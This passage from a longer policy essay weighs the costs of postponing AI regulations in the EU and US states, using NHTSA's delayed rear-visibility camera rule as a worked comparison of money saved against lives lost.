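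In the Commission's consultations, businesses of all sizes worried most about the timetable. Consumer groups and even some standards bodies wanted the work to continue at full speed, because a delay could discourage companies from investing in compliance. Counting these responses cannot show whether the proposal is sound, because companies would pay to comply early, while most of the harm from a delay would fall on other people.

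Parliament and the Council say the postponed high-risk rules address bias, unpredictable behaviour, weak security and a lack of transparency. Many of the resulting harms affect people one at a time, and an authority can order a company to stop them, although it may not be able to repair past harm. Waiting did best in this situation in the two-period example. The EU did not postpone the duties that already applied to general-purpose models, which include the most capable ones. Its delay of the high-risk rules is therefore poor evidence that legislators consider a similar delay acceptable for catastrophic risks.

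### American laws that start late

In May 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, to take effect on February 1, 2026. At a special session in August 2025, legislators could not agree on how to rewrite it, so they moved the effective date to June 30, 2026. The delay gave them another session to negotiate. They did not tie the new date to standards or to evidence of harm.

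In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a much longer delay than the EU's 16-month postponement: a ten-year ban on states enforcing most laws that regulate AI. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1. The ban had no provision for ending early if a serious danger appeared. Its supporters wanted to spare companies from having to follow different laws in different states, but without a federal law to replace them, most of what those laws covered would have gone unregulated.

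Other states chose a late start when they passed their laws, or limited the duties to large developers.

| Law | Signed | Start | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI in employment | August 2024 | January 2026 | Employers |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
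| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Large developers, with similar limits |

The start date of California's law hardly delayed its duties, but the revenue limit can defer them for much longer. A start-up whose revenue is $60 million and doubles every year needs just over three years to reach $500 million, when the heaviest duties apply. The compute limit also leaves a gap in coverage, which widens as training methods improve.

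Exempting small companies is easier to defend when compliance has a fixed cost. A $1 million audit takes 2 percent of revenue at a company with $50 million in annual revenue, and 0.2 percent at one with $500 million. But harm from a model does not shrink in proportion to its developer's revenue. A legislature could help small companies pay for the audit, or give them longer to write reports, and still require safeguards from any company whose model has a dangerous ability.

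### Cameras for reversing cars

None of the AI laws has been in force long enough to show the effects of a year's delay. Better figures are available for car safety. In February 2008 the United States enacted a law named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old whose father had accidentally backed over him. It required the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to issue a rule within three years to improve drivers' view behind their vehicles.

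NHTSA proposed a rule in December 2010, then repeatedly postponed the final version. The agency set itself a new deadline of January 2015, saying it needed more data on costs and benefits, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Safety groups sued in September 2013 to get a rule within 90 days. The agency published the final rule in April 2014, more than three years late. The US Department of Transportation said it had wanted to get the policy right and make the rule flexible and achievable.

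The rule does not name a technology, but carmakers meet it with a camera and a screen. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) attributes 210 deaths and about 15,000 injuries a year to cars and other light vehicles that hit someone while reversing. Children under five account for 31 percent of the deaths in such crashes. The agency estimates that suitable cameras would prevent 28 to 33 percent of these crashes and save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle on the road had one. That would take until about 2054, because people keep their cars for a long time.

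The rule itself would save fewer lives because carmakers were already installing cameras. NHTSA expected 73 percent of new vehicles to have one by 2018 even without the rule, so the cost and benefit of a year's delay depend on the other 27 percent, or about 4.3 million vehicles a year.

| One year's delay, under the conditions expected in 2018 | NHTSA's estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost of equipment avoided | $546 to $620 million |
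| Value of safety and other benefits lost | $265 to $396 million |
| Net saving | $161 to $315 million |
| Deaths not prevented | 13 to 15 |
| Injuries not prevented | 1,125 to 1,332 |

The deaths and injuries occur over the lifetime of the vehicles, and the second row already includes their monetary value. Each dollar spent on the cameras returned between 49 and 71 cents in priced benefits, so by this measure a year's delay was worthwhile.

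Whether the delay did harm depends on the value placed on a life. NHTSA calculated that the rule cost $15.9 to $26.3 million for each life saved, after counting serious injuries as a fraction of a death and subtracting other savings. That is well above the usual official value of about $10 million per life. If a life is valued at more than $26.3 million, the delay did harm under all of NHTSA's assumptions.

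NHTSA gave reasons to value them more highly. Small children cannot protect themselves, and the driver is often a parent or another relative, whose suffering the agency could not convert into dollars. Congress had already decided that drivers needed a better view, so the agency had no authority to reject the rule over its cost.

### What three years of waiting changed

The estimated cost of the cameras fell during the delay. In its 2010 proposal, NHTSA estimated $159 to $203 for a vehicle without a screen and $58 to $88 for a vehicle with one. By 2014 the estimates were $132 to $142 and $43 to $45. The midpoint of the first range fell by 24 percent and that of the second by 40 percent, or roughly 8 and 14 percent a year. Part of the fall came from better measurement. The agency had taken camera systems apart to work out what each component cost, and it allowed for savings from larger production.

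The falling price of cameras was no reason to start later, as with the running cost of monitoring. Each year's new vehicles need their own cameras, so a year's delay saves only the cost of equipping that year's vehicles.

The American Action Forum, a think tank that usually favours lighter regulation, reported that the yearly cost of the rule had fallen from $2.36 billion in the proposal to $924 million in the final version. Much of that fall came from carmakers installing cameras before the rule required them. NHTSA no longer counted those cameras as a cost of the rule, but car buyers still paid for them. The $924 million was the top of NHTSA's range for a scenario in which only 59 percent of vehicles would have had cameras without the law. NHTSA considered 73 percent more likely. The think tank's comparison of costs with benefits is fair in one respect, since it also used the highest benefit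 estimate from that scenario, $595 million.

The lower figure, 59 percent of vehicles already equipped, may better describe the years in which the delay took effect. At that level, the rule's costs and benefits are about 50 percent larger, and the rule would have prevented about 20 to 23 deaths in each year of delay. Over three years, the delay leads to 60 to 70 deaths and a net saving of very roughly $0.7 to $1.4 billion at the agency's prices.

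The additional research did not change the decision. NHTSA wrote that nothing it learned after 2010 supported abandoning its proposed approach. The wait therefore had little option value, since both the research and the act of Congress supported the same rule. The delay's main benefit to the country was three years of cheaper cars.

Carmakers had another four years to comply, the most the law allowed. They had to equip 10 percent of new vehicles in the year from May 2016, 40 percent in the following year and all from May 2018. During the first two years, a camera only had to show the required area behind the vehicle. Requirements for image size, speed and durability came later, so that companies did not have to redesign systems outside their normal schedule. Legislators could do the same for AI by requiring a simple version of a safeguard immediately and the full version later. Under the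 EU's postponement, by contrast, companies have no high-risk duties until the new dates.

### How far the comparison carries

Delay was fairly safe in the car case because cameras help owners park, so buyers wanted them and most carmakers would have offered them without a rule. AI customers get little direct benefit when a developer protects its model weights from spies or makes its model refuse to help with weapons. Developers may still add such safeguards voluntarily, but a legislature that waits has less reason to expect most of the industry to do so.

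NHTSA also had years of accident records, so it could predict the harm from another year's delay with some confidence. Delay would have been a mistake only if the priced benefits were at least 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as it estimated. With AI, an estimate of the hazard rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. In the earlier example of the $100 million safeguard, a year's delay breaks even at a hazard rate of 0.7 percent. Waiting gains about $31 million if the true rate is 0.07 percent and loses $315 million if it is 7 percent.

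The possible loss from a dangerous AI model also has no comparable upper limit. Another year without the camera rule could not have caused thousands of extra deaths, because only about 210 people a year died in the accidents it was meant to prevent. When NHTSA did act, each new camera worked as well as it would have three years earlier, but a law that requires security for model weights does nothing about a copy stolen the year before.

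The comparison applies best to the EU's high-risk rules, which address frequent harms to individuals. Governments could count wrongful refusals, as NHTSA counts accidents, and publish the number next to the savings. They could also do more about their own delays. In both cases, public authorities missed a deadline before companies got more time. NHTSA was sued for being late, whereas the EU member states that failed to name their authorities on time got an easier timetable along with the companies.
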